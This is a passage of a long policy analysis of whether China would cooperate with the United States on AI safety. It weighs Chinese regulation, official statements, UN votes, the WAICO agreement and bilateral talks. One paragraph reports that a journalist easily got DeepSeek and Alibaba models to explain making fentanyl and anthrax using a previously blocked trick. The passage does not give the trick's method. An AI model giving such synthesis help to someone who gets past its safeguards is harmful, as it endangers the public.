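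Open models are the hardest case for optimists about China's AI regulation. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment that treats Chinese AI as a security threat, counted at least seven Chinese developers releasing highly capable open models. Chinese legal scholars at Tongji University have warned that the country lacks good ways to assess such models or track their spread. Beijing introduced new AI export controls in autumn 2026, but Concordia AI judged that they would not end open releases.

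The two sides disagree mainly about what China's leaders would do if they came to fear frontier AI while it was still helping the economy. No rule has tested that yet. Ant and the games companies threatened interests that the Party already cared about, and restraining them did not help a foreign rival. If the government required companies to test models for dangerous abilities before publishing their weights, that would be much better evidence, because it would interfere with a strategy that Beijing supports.

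The United States doesn't do better by this standard. It has no compulsory registration, and the government gets an early look at new models only if the companies agree. Yet American models scored better on Concordia AI's tests. American companies have taken some precautions that no law required. Chinese law also requires a good deal that has little to do with preventing catastrophe. An observer could easily misjudge either country by looking only at its laws.

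China's domestic record is direct evidence about safety measures that each country adopts in parallel. So far, it gives more reason to expect better safeguards against cyberattacks than to expect safeguards against loss of control. The record is weaker evidence about whether China would accept a limit on training. Beijing can relax its own rules whenever it likes and doesn't have to show foreigners how it enforces them, so even strict rules would not prove that it would accept inspectors. Lax rules don't prove that it would refuse a treaty either, since a country that is behind may race and still prefer a limit on both sides.

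## Weigh China's public statements and votes

China's leaders have often told other governments that AI must stay under human control, but they give up very little by saying so. Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so it reveals little about what the speaker intends.

A public statement is stronger evidence of a government's intentions when a sincere government would be much more likely to make it than an insincere one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing wants both countries to hold back. If a government that wanted this would call for restraint 90 percent of the time, and one that didn't would still do so 80 percent of the time, hearing the call should raise the observer's estimate only to about 43 percent. If half of sincere governments would offer to admit foreign inspectors, but only a tenth of insicere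 ones would, that offer should raise the estimate from 40 percent to about 77 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it is useful to judge how much each statement reveals before counting it as evidence.

Four questions help with the grading:

- Who made it? Xi can bind every ministry, while an ambassador repeats existing policy and a professor speaks for nobody else.
- To whom? Chinese officials may treat a leader's words as instructions. With a foreign audience, the speaker may mainly want its good opinion.
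- How specific is it? A company can agree that AI should be safe and carry on exactly as before.
- What does it commit China to? If outsiders could never tell whether China had broken a promise, the promise is worth little.

| Statement | Speaker and main audience | Most specific point on safety | What it commits China to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi and the foreign ministry, to developing countries | Test AI systems according to how risky they are | Nothing that outsiders could check |
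| Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025 | A member of the Politburo Standing Committee, to foreign politicians and business leaders | Negotiate robust rules through the UN | Taking part in discussions |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | The government, to foreign delegates in Shanghai | Share information about threats and respond to emergencies | Nothing with a deadline |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | The cabinet's information office, to other governments | Keep weapons under human control | A general promise to avoid an AI arms race |
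| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Xi, to foreign delegates and Chinese officials | Set up early warning and emergency response systems | Aid to developing countries, but no limit on Chinese AI |

### How the official language has changed

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum for countries in Belt and Road, China's worldwide infrastructure programme. It is mostly a list of principles, including human control of AI. The foreign ministry also used it to condemn "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before Xi spoke, so the document was partly a complaint about them.

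Ding spoke more urgently at Davos in January 2025. He warned that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would face a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) led with the warning because so few officials rank as high as Ding. But his speech was mainly about trade, and he did not suggest that any Chinese company should slow down, including DeepSeek, which had published its R1 model the day before.

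The government became more specific in July 2025, when it proposed in its 13-point Action Plan that countries test AI for risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies together. Fourteen months later it agreed to an incident channel with the United States, a small part of what it had proposed. That doesn't prove that Beijing meant the rest, but the plan was a clue to what it would later agree to.

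The white paper of 27 November 2025 was narrower. It highlighted the danger of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, which Concordia AI believed no central government policy document had done before, but its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber threats did not mention AI. Concordia AI suspected that officials singled out chemicals because China had recently co-hosted a workshop on the subject with the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. On military AI, the government called for human control, quality checks and plans for responding to failures. It also repeated its commitment to avoid an arms race, but breaches of that commitment would be hard to identify because each side can claim that it is only keeping up.

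In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told the Shanghai conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' responses, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that this was Xi's first known use of the phrase specifically about AI. He had raised the same worry with the Politburo in January, but about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group added that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their speeches or mention it in passing.

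Xi's speech is the best evidence of the five because officials who want to please him now have a reason to work on the problem. Kendra Schaefer expects them to require more testing before release and to restrict what Chinese developers can publish. If they do, the speech will have led to rules that burden Chinese companies.

What Xi fears is less clear. Arcesati pointed out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology, and she was not convinced that Xi shared Western researchers' worries about AI with goals of its own. The word *anquan* is also ambiguous. It means both "safety" and "security", as Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* explains.

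Xi's promises also show his priorities. Besides the training places for developing countries, he pledged a weather-warning system for 30 countries and AI centres with six regional groups. He attached no number or date to anything he said about safety. Safety was the second of his four themes, after a call to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" by sharing open-source AI.

### Quotations chosen by an advocate

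MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) presents some of these statements as signs that China wants to cooperate. MIRI wrote the draft treaty that would cap AI training, so it is an advocate, and it chose favourable quotations. The quotations are genuine, but readers should check the full texts.

For example, MIRI quotes Xi's call for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control". In his next sentence, which MIRI leaves out, Xi said that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Beijing usually describes American chip controls this way. The two sentences suggest that Xi would come to any negotiation with a complaint about those controls as well as a fear of losing control of AI.

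The memo also mixes speakers of very different rank. Five of its twelve entries mention catastrophic or existential dangers, or human extinction, and all five rely on scientists and scholars. The officials' language is milder, although in July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that people must always be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

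Expert reports show the same difference. In November 2025, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published a plan through the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises. They proposed international emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments and stop companies from deploying a model. This goes well beyond the five official statements. But Concordia AI noticed that the official accounts of the conference's main sessions did not discuss AI safety, so the plan is weak evidence of what the leadership would accept.

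### What China has signed and refused

Signing a text commits a government slightly more than giving a speech, because others can quote the text back to it. The table lists the main international texts on AI safety and military AI, none of which is a binding treaty, and the American position on each.

| Date | Text or vote | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, military AI summit, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
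| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Signed | Signed |
| November 2023 | Political declaration on military AI, first endorsements | Did not join | Led it |
| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Voted for |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement, AI safety summit, Seoul | Did not sign | Signed |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, military AI summit, Seoul | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
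| February 2025 | Paris AI summit statement | Signed | Did not sign |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Voted against |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Did not vote for it | Voted against |
| February 2026 | Military AI summit declaration, A Coruña, Spain | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| February 2026 | New Delhi AI summit declaration | Signed | Signed |

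China signs broad statements about civilian AI fairly readily. At Bletchley Park in Britain, it agreed that many AI risks are international and that countries should deal with them together, though the declaration left each country to decide what to do. China was more reluctant to endorse military texts, especially once they became more detailed. It endorsed the short call to action at The Hague but declined the longer blueprint in Seoul the following year.

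A government can refuse to endorse a text without rejecting its contents. Two months after China declined the Seoul blueprint, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 neither country supported the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, although both had accepted that principle. Governments also care about who wrote a document, what else is in it and which other countries would gain a say over their forces.

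China's position on autonomous weapons shows how much can depend on definitions. In 2018 it told a UN meeting in Geneva that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once launched and that could learn to exceed human expectations. The ban would still have allowed a drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch. Few generals would want a weapon that met China's definition, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

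The American record has changed more than China's. Under Biden, the United States signed most of these texts and led one of them. Under Trump, it refused to sign the Paris statement and voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, though it had supported an earlier one in 2023. It did join China in signing the New Delhi declaration.

The two countries also disagree about the UN's role. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu urged the major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, according to Concordia AI, and the next day he backed the UN's new scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the Security Council debate that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February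 2026, China voted in favour and the United States was one of only two countries to vote against.

In September 2026 a reporter asked whether talks between China and the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered that the UN should be the main channel but that China was willing to continue the talks (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Many developing countries are friendly to China, and each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Beijing can therefore sincerely support the UN while expecting to do well there.

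### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general watching. The first members included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of the month. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists all eight. The United States has not joined.

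WAICO's powers are modest. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the agreement article by article. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, train people, bring technical standards closer together and encourage open-source development. Its purposes include dealing with AI's risks, but none of the functions Magliveras lists would let it inspect a data centre or stop a training run. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as common standards, compatible systems and support for open source, with no mention among them of restricting dangerous models.

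A Council of all members will decide by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 of them could carry a vote. So China would have no formal veto, whereas it could block any decision under MIRI's draft treaty. China would still have a lot of influence as the host and the member with the most AI to offer. A country can leave with a year's notice.

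The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Magliveras worries that with so few members the organization could be little more than a bilateral arrangement, since two of the three would be enough for a meeting. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision that Beijing Daily republished from Xinhua. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of 38 founding members to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. After that, the agreement needed at most one more ratification.

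Specialists mostly expect WAICO to spread Chinese technology and win support for Chinese positions. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová describes it as a container for projects China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it could give Beijing a standing group of supporters at the UN and open markets to Chinese models. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 fears it will gradually normalize state control of information by training officials and setting standards.

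Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies have not been very successful, but considers this offer more attractive than most. Developing countries that can't afford the best American models may welcome cheap Chinese ones. Blablová thinks WAICO could also improve safety by encouraging better testing of the Chinese models its members use. However, nothing in the agreement obliges China to improve testing.

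WAICO shows that China will ratify an international AI agreement quickly when it has designed the terms and gives up almost nothing. It is therefore poor evidence of whether China would accept a training limit. China could also cite WAICO as proof of its good behaviour while refusing stricter rules elsewhere.

### Why a country that is behind calls for restraint

Sceptics argue that Beijing's language can be explained by its position in the AI race. A country that is behind benefits from a slowdown by the leader and from a larger say in the rules, so it would call for both even if it did not fear AI. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, reported that Xi used the Shanghai speech to express China's ambition to take a leading role in setting global standards.

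The China Media Project has gathered evidence for this reading. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was a "strategic lever" in the global technology race. When the Cyberspace Administration released its 2025 safety framework, an official expert commentary said it would help "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. Alex Colville also easily got models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to explain how to make fentanyl and anthrax, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. A government that put safety first would probably have pressed its companies to fix this. But the tests date from 2025, and they may show neglect or a focus on censorship rather than insincerity.

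The problem remains even if China would be willing to hold back. In the earlier stag hunt example, with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe when one country races and 40 percent when both do, China does best if both countries hold back. If China decides to race, its payoff is −16 if the United States holds back and −40 if the United States races too, so it would still want to convince Americans that it planned to stop. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that your promise to cooperate gives the other side little evidence of what you will do if you would want them to cooperate either way.

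The timing of China's statements doesn't fit the sceptics' explanation well. Lu observed that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and began to speak about it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. If Beijing only wanted to slow down the leader, it should have pressed hardest for restraint when its models were furthest behind. Officials may have become more worried because the models became more dangerous. Lu also suggests, less flatteringly, that China now has foreign customers to reassure and wants to look like a credible leader.

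Either motive could support an agreement. Governments usually sign treaties because they expect to gain from them. If China wanted a training limit mainly to stop America from pulling further ahead, it would have a reason to keep the limit as long as America would pull away without it. That motive would weaken if China caught up, or if it found a way to keep training beyond the limit in secret while America complied.

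A negotiator therefore needs to know whether China wants both countries to stop or only the United States, and can find out by asking China to give something up on the same day as the United States. Chinese leaders did not offer in any of the five statements to stop training a model if the United States did the same. Such an offer from Xi, with a date and a way for Americans to check that China had complied, would be much harder to explain as an attempt to slow a rival.

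## Study the talks between China and the United States

Neither government has announced such an offer from Xi. But talks can reveal more than speeches, because each side has to choose whom to send, what to ask for and whether to follow up. The table lists the official talks on AI since 2024 and the leaders' meetings that produced results.

| Date and place | Who took part | What the Americans wanted | What the Chinese wanted | Result |
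|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy experts | To discuss extreme risks | Looser export controls | No agreement at the time |
| November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same | A shared principle |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | To keep powerful models from non-state actors | A broader discussion of developing and governing AI | A promise to hold talks |
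| September 2026, New York | Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Vice Premier He Lifeng | An incident channel | Not disclosed | AI talks within a trade round |
| September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | An incident channel, but no new guardrails | AI under human control, and a relationship based on reciprocity | An AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Progress on the dialogue | Coordination on AI's security risks | According to Bessent, a promise on military AI |

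### Geneva and the promise on nuclear weapons

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, led the Chinese side.

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts to the meeting to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Singer concluded that the meeting produced no meaningful progress. But China's choice of delegates is only weak evidence that it didn't care about safety, because its foreign ministry handled AI diplomacy and had few technical staff to send.

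The meeting may also have achieved more than Singer allows. In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI Safety in China* traces that agreement back to Geneva. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, studied the talks for the research group GovAI. In *ChinaTalk*, shortly before the September 2026 summit, he advised the governments to start with one or two narrow subjects, as they did with nuclear command in 2024.

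The nuclear promise shows that the two governments could agree on a principle within six months, even while they were arguing about chips. But the promise required little sacrifice from either government.

### Two years without official talks

The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. The change of administration in Washington interrupted the talks, and nothing suggests that China alone was responsible for the gap.

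Experts from the two countries kept meeting unofficially. In November 2025 more than 30 people met in Dubai, including Da Wei, the director of Tsinghua CISS, and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. They used specific scenarios to compare what each side meant by "loss of control" and discussed how to sort AI risks into levels, according to the centre's own account, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (CISS, 2025). At the next round, in Munich in February 2026, more than 40 participants discussed the same two subjects and misuse by non-state actors (CISS, 2026).

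Governments need such definitions before they can decide which accidents to report, even if this seems slow. All three subjects have since come up in official talks or in Chinese proposals for them. The experts may not be the reason, since these are also the obvious subjects to raise.

Some Chinese scholars also wanted the official talks back. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, called for their revival at Davos in January 2026.

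### Claude Mythos and the Beijing summit

Anthropic's Claude Mythos gave both governments a more urgent reason to talk. Just before the Beijing summit, Singer wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent had warned that criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale, which may help explain why a treasury secretary took up the subject.

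Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon, so the Americans had reason to care how China handled them. Chinese officials also had reason to talk, because an American company already had such a model. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing. It argued that only China and the United States had the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective rules.

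Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in mid-May. Bessent ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. He said the talks were meant to keep powerful models from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks.

On 19 May, four days after Trump left, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Guo said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, but he gave no date and did not mention non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had called for a "race to the top" on safety, which could include much more than keeping models from terrorists.

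The talks began about 18 weeks after the summit, later than Bessent's timetable of four to eight weeks. The delay fits the sceptics' prediction that China would stall, but Beijing had never confirmed the timetable, and neither government has said publicly who caused the delay. Kimmel notes that either side might want to talk without doing anything, perhaps to look responsible or to put off binding rules.

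### New York and Washington

As the September talks approached, China and the United States still disagreed over chips, regulation and alleged copying of technology (AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). On 20 September, He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York for trade talks that also covered AI (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). They discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

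China had given the subject to a much more senior official. He Lifeng is a vice premier, whereas Yang ran one department of a ministry, so He Lifeng is better placed to get other parts of the government to act. But his main responsibility is the economy, and Bessent's department has little experience with AI. The Americans had complained that China sent diplomats to a technical discussion in Geneva. He Lifeng and Bessent, both trade negotiators, might have had the same trouble if they had tried to define an AI emergency.

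Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese government listed eight results, with AI seventh, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

A news agency report republished as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the visit as more pomp than substance. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The analysts have a point because, although joining a working group takes little commitment, officials who meet regularly have a chance to settle the details that a summit leaves out.

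*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which agree on the main points. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026". The White House called the technology "super intelligence" throughout, and Beijing called it AI.

The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)), but Beijing doesn't appear to have adopted it. In Xinhua's English report of their next meeting, in Shenzhen, Trump uses the term while Xi talks about "artificial intelligence". The choice of term doesn't itself affect safety, but the discrepancy suggests that the White House can announce a Chinese commitment that Beijing doesn't treat as one.

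### The Shenzhen meeting and the promise on military AI

Bessent described the administration's plans to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He expected the governments to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue.

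Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip and said competition over AI would not affect it.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also reports that Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence, in the same sentence as farm products and energy. The article doesn't mention a military agreement.

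The two accounts are compatible. Human control of AI in general would include weapons, and China had called for human control of military AI in its November 2025 white paper. Xi may well have accepted what Bessent described. Or he may have expressed general approval that Bessent then presented as an agreement, or agreed to something in private that he didn't want to publicise.

Bessent's earlier statements help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. In May he was right that the leaders had agreed to talks, but too optimistic about when they would begin. So Xi probably accepted some principle about military AI, but its exact terms are less certain. By contrast, both leaders endorsed the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons. A promise that only one government has announced is harder to enforce, because the other government can later deny having made it and its generals have no public instruction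 to follow.

Even on Bessent's account, the promise leaves a lot open, including what counts as a "major" military action.

### What happened to the November dialogue

Both governments had planned another exchange on AI for November, separate from the leaders' meeting. In the remarks from his 10 November speech quoted by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, Bessent indicated only that Washington had started work on a new round, though Sputnik's headline announced that the two countries had launched one. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still to come.

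Xinhua's report on Shenzhen doesn't mention a separate AI session. Five days after the leaders met, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"). Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare pre-release testing methods would be a start, although comparing methods doesn't oblige companies to use them.

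Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They will have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs, because they have not yet completed a tariff deal covering about $30 billion of imports from each country.

### What the incident channel still lacks

EconoTimes reported in mid-November that the governments had not publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. They also have not published a threshold for using the channel. Without one, an American official might report every model that broke out of a test environment, while a Chinese official reported only attacks that did damage. Each could then accuse the other of hiding something, even though both believed they were keeping the agreement.

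The most detailed agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue will discuss in November"), someone involved in the Chinese negotiations explained that time had been very short in September, so the governments planned to take up specific problems in November. The article suggested three subjects:

- **Levels of risk:** which situations count as major risks, and when a model's behaviour counts as a serious loss of control.
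- **Incident reports:** which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do if a country fails to report one.
- **Wider participation:** how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

Yuyuan Tantian's proposal on incident reports goes further than anything the governments have announced, because it would impose some consequence on a country that stayed silent, which the American proposal for a voluntary channel would not. Yuyuan Tantian can't commit Beijing to this, but as a state media account, it probably wouldn't propose obligations that the leadership had already rejected. If Chinese negotiators formally proposed the same obligations, that would be better evidence of cooperation than the voluntary channel itself.

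A channel is also useless when one side refuses to use it. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2022, China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

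An AI incident could put more pressure on China to answer a hotline. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI system that then attacked American computers, Beijing would want to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. But it might first want to find out what had happened, and its officials might fear blame for admitting the accident. Routine calls about minor incidents would give both sides practice before a crisis and show whether China now treats hotlines differently than it did in the past.

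### Which subjects could survive the rivalry

Kimmel asked 13 specialists which subjects the governments could usefully discuss. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six worked on unofficial dialogues or AI safety. They rated 12 subjects from 1 to 5 on how much progress was feasible and how much it would reduce serious risks.

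Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were more pessimistic than the second group about achieving it on nearly every subject. The former officials gave only two subjects a better-than-even chance of a productive dialogue, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software.

When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the top subjects included weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, and misuse by non-state actors. A terrorist with a biological weapon threatens both countries, and specialists can discuss the danger without first agreeing on who should lead in AI.

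The sample is tiny, and Kimmel found the participants through personal contacts and referrals. Former officials may also expect too little because they remember negotiations that failed for reasons unrelated to AI. But their experience is a reason not to assume that two governments will cooperate just because they face the same danger. Kimmel considers treaties unlikely in the near term and hopes that exchanges of information will lead to more ambitious agreements.

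### The exchange of chips for safety

China's delegates went to Geneva hoping for looser export controls. Western analysts have since discussed a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures in return.

Such a deal could make restraint more attractive to China by adding a benefit it would lose if it cheated, since chips arrive in batches and Washington could stop later deliveries. It would also address a common Chinese complaint that Americans ask China to cooperate on safety while trying to hold back its industry.

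Singer wants the United States to reject the exchange in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. He doesn't argue the point at length, but he observes that China has begun to take extreme risks seriously for its own reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that Shanghai AI Lab's tests for such risks had produced results similar to Anthropic's. If China will test its models anyway, the United States doesn't need to offer chips in exchange, and doing so might encourage China to hold back measures it would otherwise have taken.

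The timing of the exchange is another difficulty, because China could keep using the chips it had received for years after it stopped keeping its safety promises. Those chips would also narrow the American lead and give American companies less room to slow down for safety.

These objections are strong if China offers only better testing, but weaker if it offers a verified training limit, because China would be giving up much more than its own safety concerns would lead it to give up without a trade. The chips would also be less dangerous, since inspectors would know where they were and could check what China was using them for. But Beijing has not publicly offered a training limit in exchange for anything.

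China may also want American chips less than it did in 2024. The United States has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 and some mid-range chips, while keeping strict controls on the best chips and the machines that make them (DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*). Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. The most tempting American offer might now be chipmaking machines, or a promise not to add restrictions.

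Each country is also trying to depend less on the other. NCAFP (2026), a report by a working group of the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, explains that the United States is looking for other suppliers of processed rare earths, which are used in magnets and electronics, while China is developing its own advanced technology. Both are using the truce in their trade dispute to prepare for the next round. As China makes better chips, the United States will be able to get less in return for selling its own, so a deal based on chips may be easier to reach now than in a few years.

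Kimmel wants the governments to discuss export controls only in their economic talks, so that the issue doesn't disrupt the safety talks. But the September exchange on AI was part of the economic talks. If Bessent and He Lifeng continue to handle both subjects, either could slow the AI talks to gain something on trade. One advantage of the arrangement is that the same two people would have the authority to include chips in a larger agreement if their leaders ever wanted one.

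### Reciprocity and the new chip restrictions

Chinese officials say they want relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and Bessent says he wants "balance and reciprocity". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has explained what reciprocity could mean for AI safety. Each country would tell the other about accidents and share its methods for testing models, including how it tries to make them misbehave. Washington could not impose its own rules on China or use safety as a reason to restrict ordinary AI products and scientific exchange.

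If both countries had the same duty to report accidents, American companies would probably have more to report at first, because they build the most capable models and test them more thoroughly for extreme dangers. A Chinese company that didn't test for these dangers could honestly report that it had found none. A reciprocal agreement would therefore need minimum standards for testing as well as rules for reporting. Washington would also struggle to meet its own obligations, because American companies decide for themselves whether to let the government examine their models before release.

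The two governments' actions on chips have been less balanced than their words. On 12 November a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* ("China-US dialogue and cooperation on AI help to manage risks"), accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Four days later the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions to chips in data centres outside China from which Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that this remote access "has been curtailed".

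The timing was awkward, since Xi met Trump only three days later. It may have had more to do with American politics than with the summit, because Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been under pressure over chip controls after a scandal at Nvidia. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the restrictions as one of several tests of the truce.

Xi went ahead with the meeting and called for closer coordination on AI safety. This is evidence that China will continue talks that require little sacrifice even while the United States tightens its chip controls. It doesn't show that China would accept a training limit under the same conditions. Xi also had other reasons to keep relations calm, including trade and Taiwan.

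China also restricts exports. It had suspended its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026, but could reimpose them. Each country's ability to hurt the other's industry gives both a reason to negotiate, but also makes each suspect that the other will use any dependence against it.

### Whether China could rely on the United States

A Chinese analyst could examine American willingness to cooperate the same way Americans examine China's. The analyst would start with Trump, who can make an agreement and whose officials would have to carry it out. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In September he agreed to the incident channel but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

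Trump's position in November was mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). An agreement that limited both countries might meet that condition. But on the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Bessent then described America's technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An analyst in Beijing would probably conclude that Trump would accept hotlines and statements of principle but not a limit on training.

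The analyst would next ask whether an American promise would last. Several have not:

- **The Iran nuclear deal.** China helped to negotiate the 2015 agreement. Trump left it in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments.
- **The Paris climate agreement.** The United States joined under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again when Trump returned.
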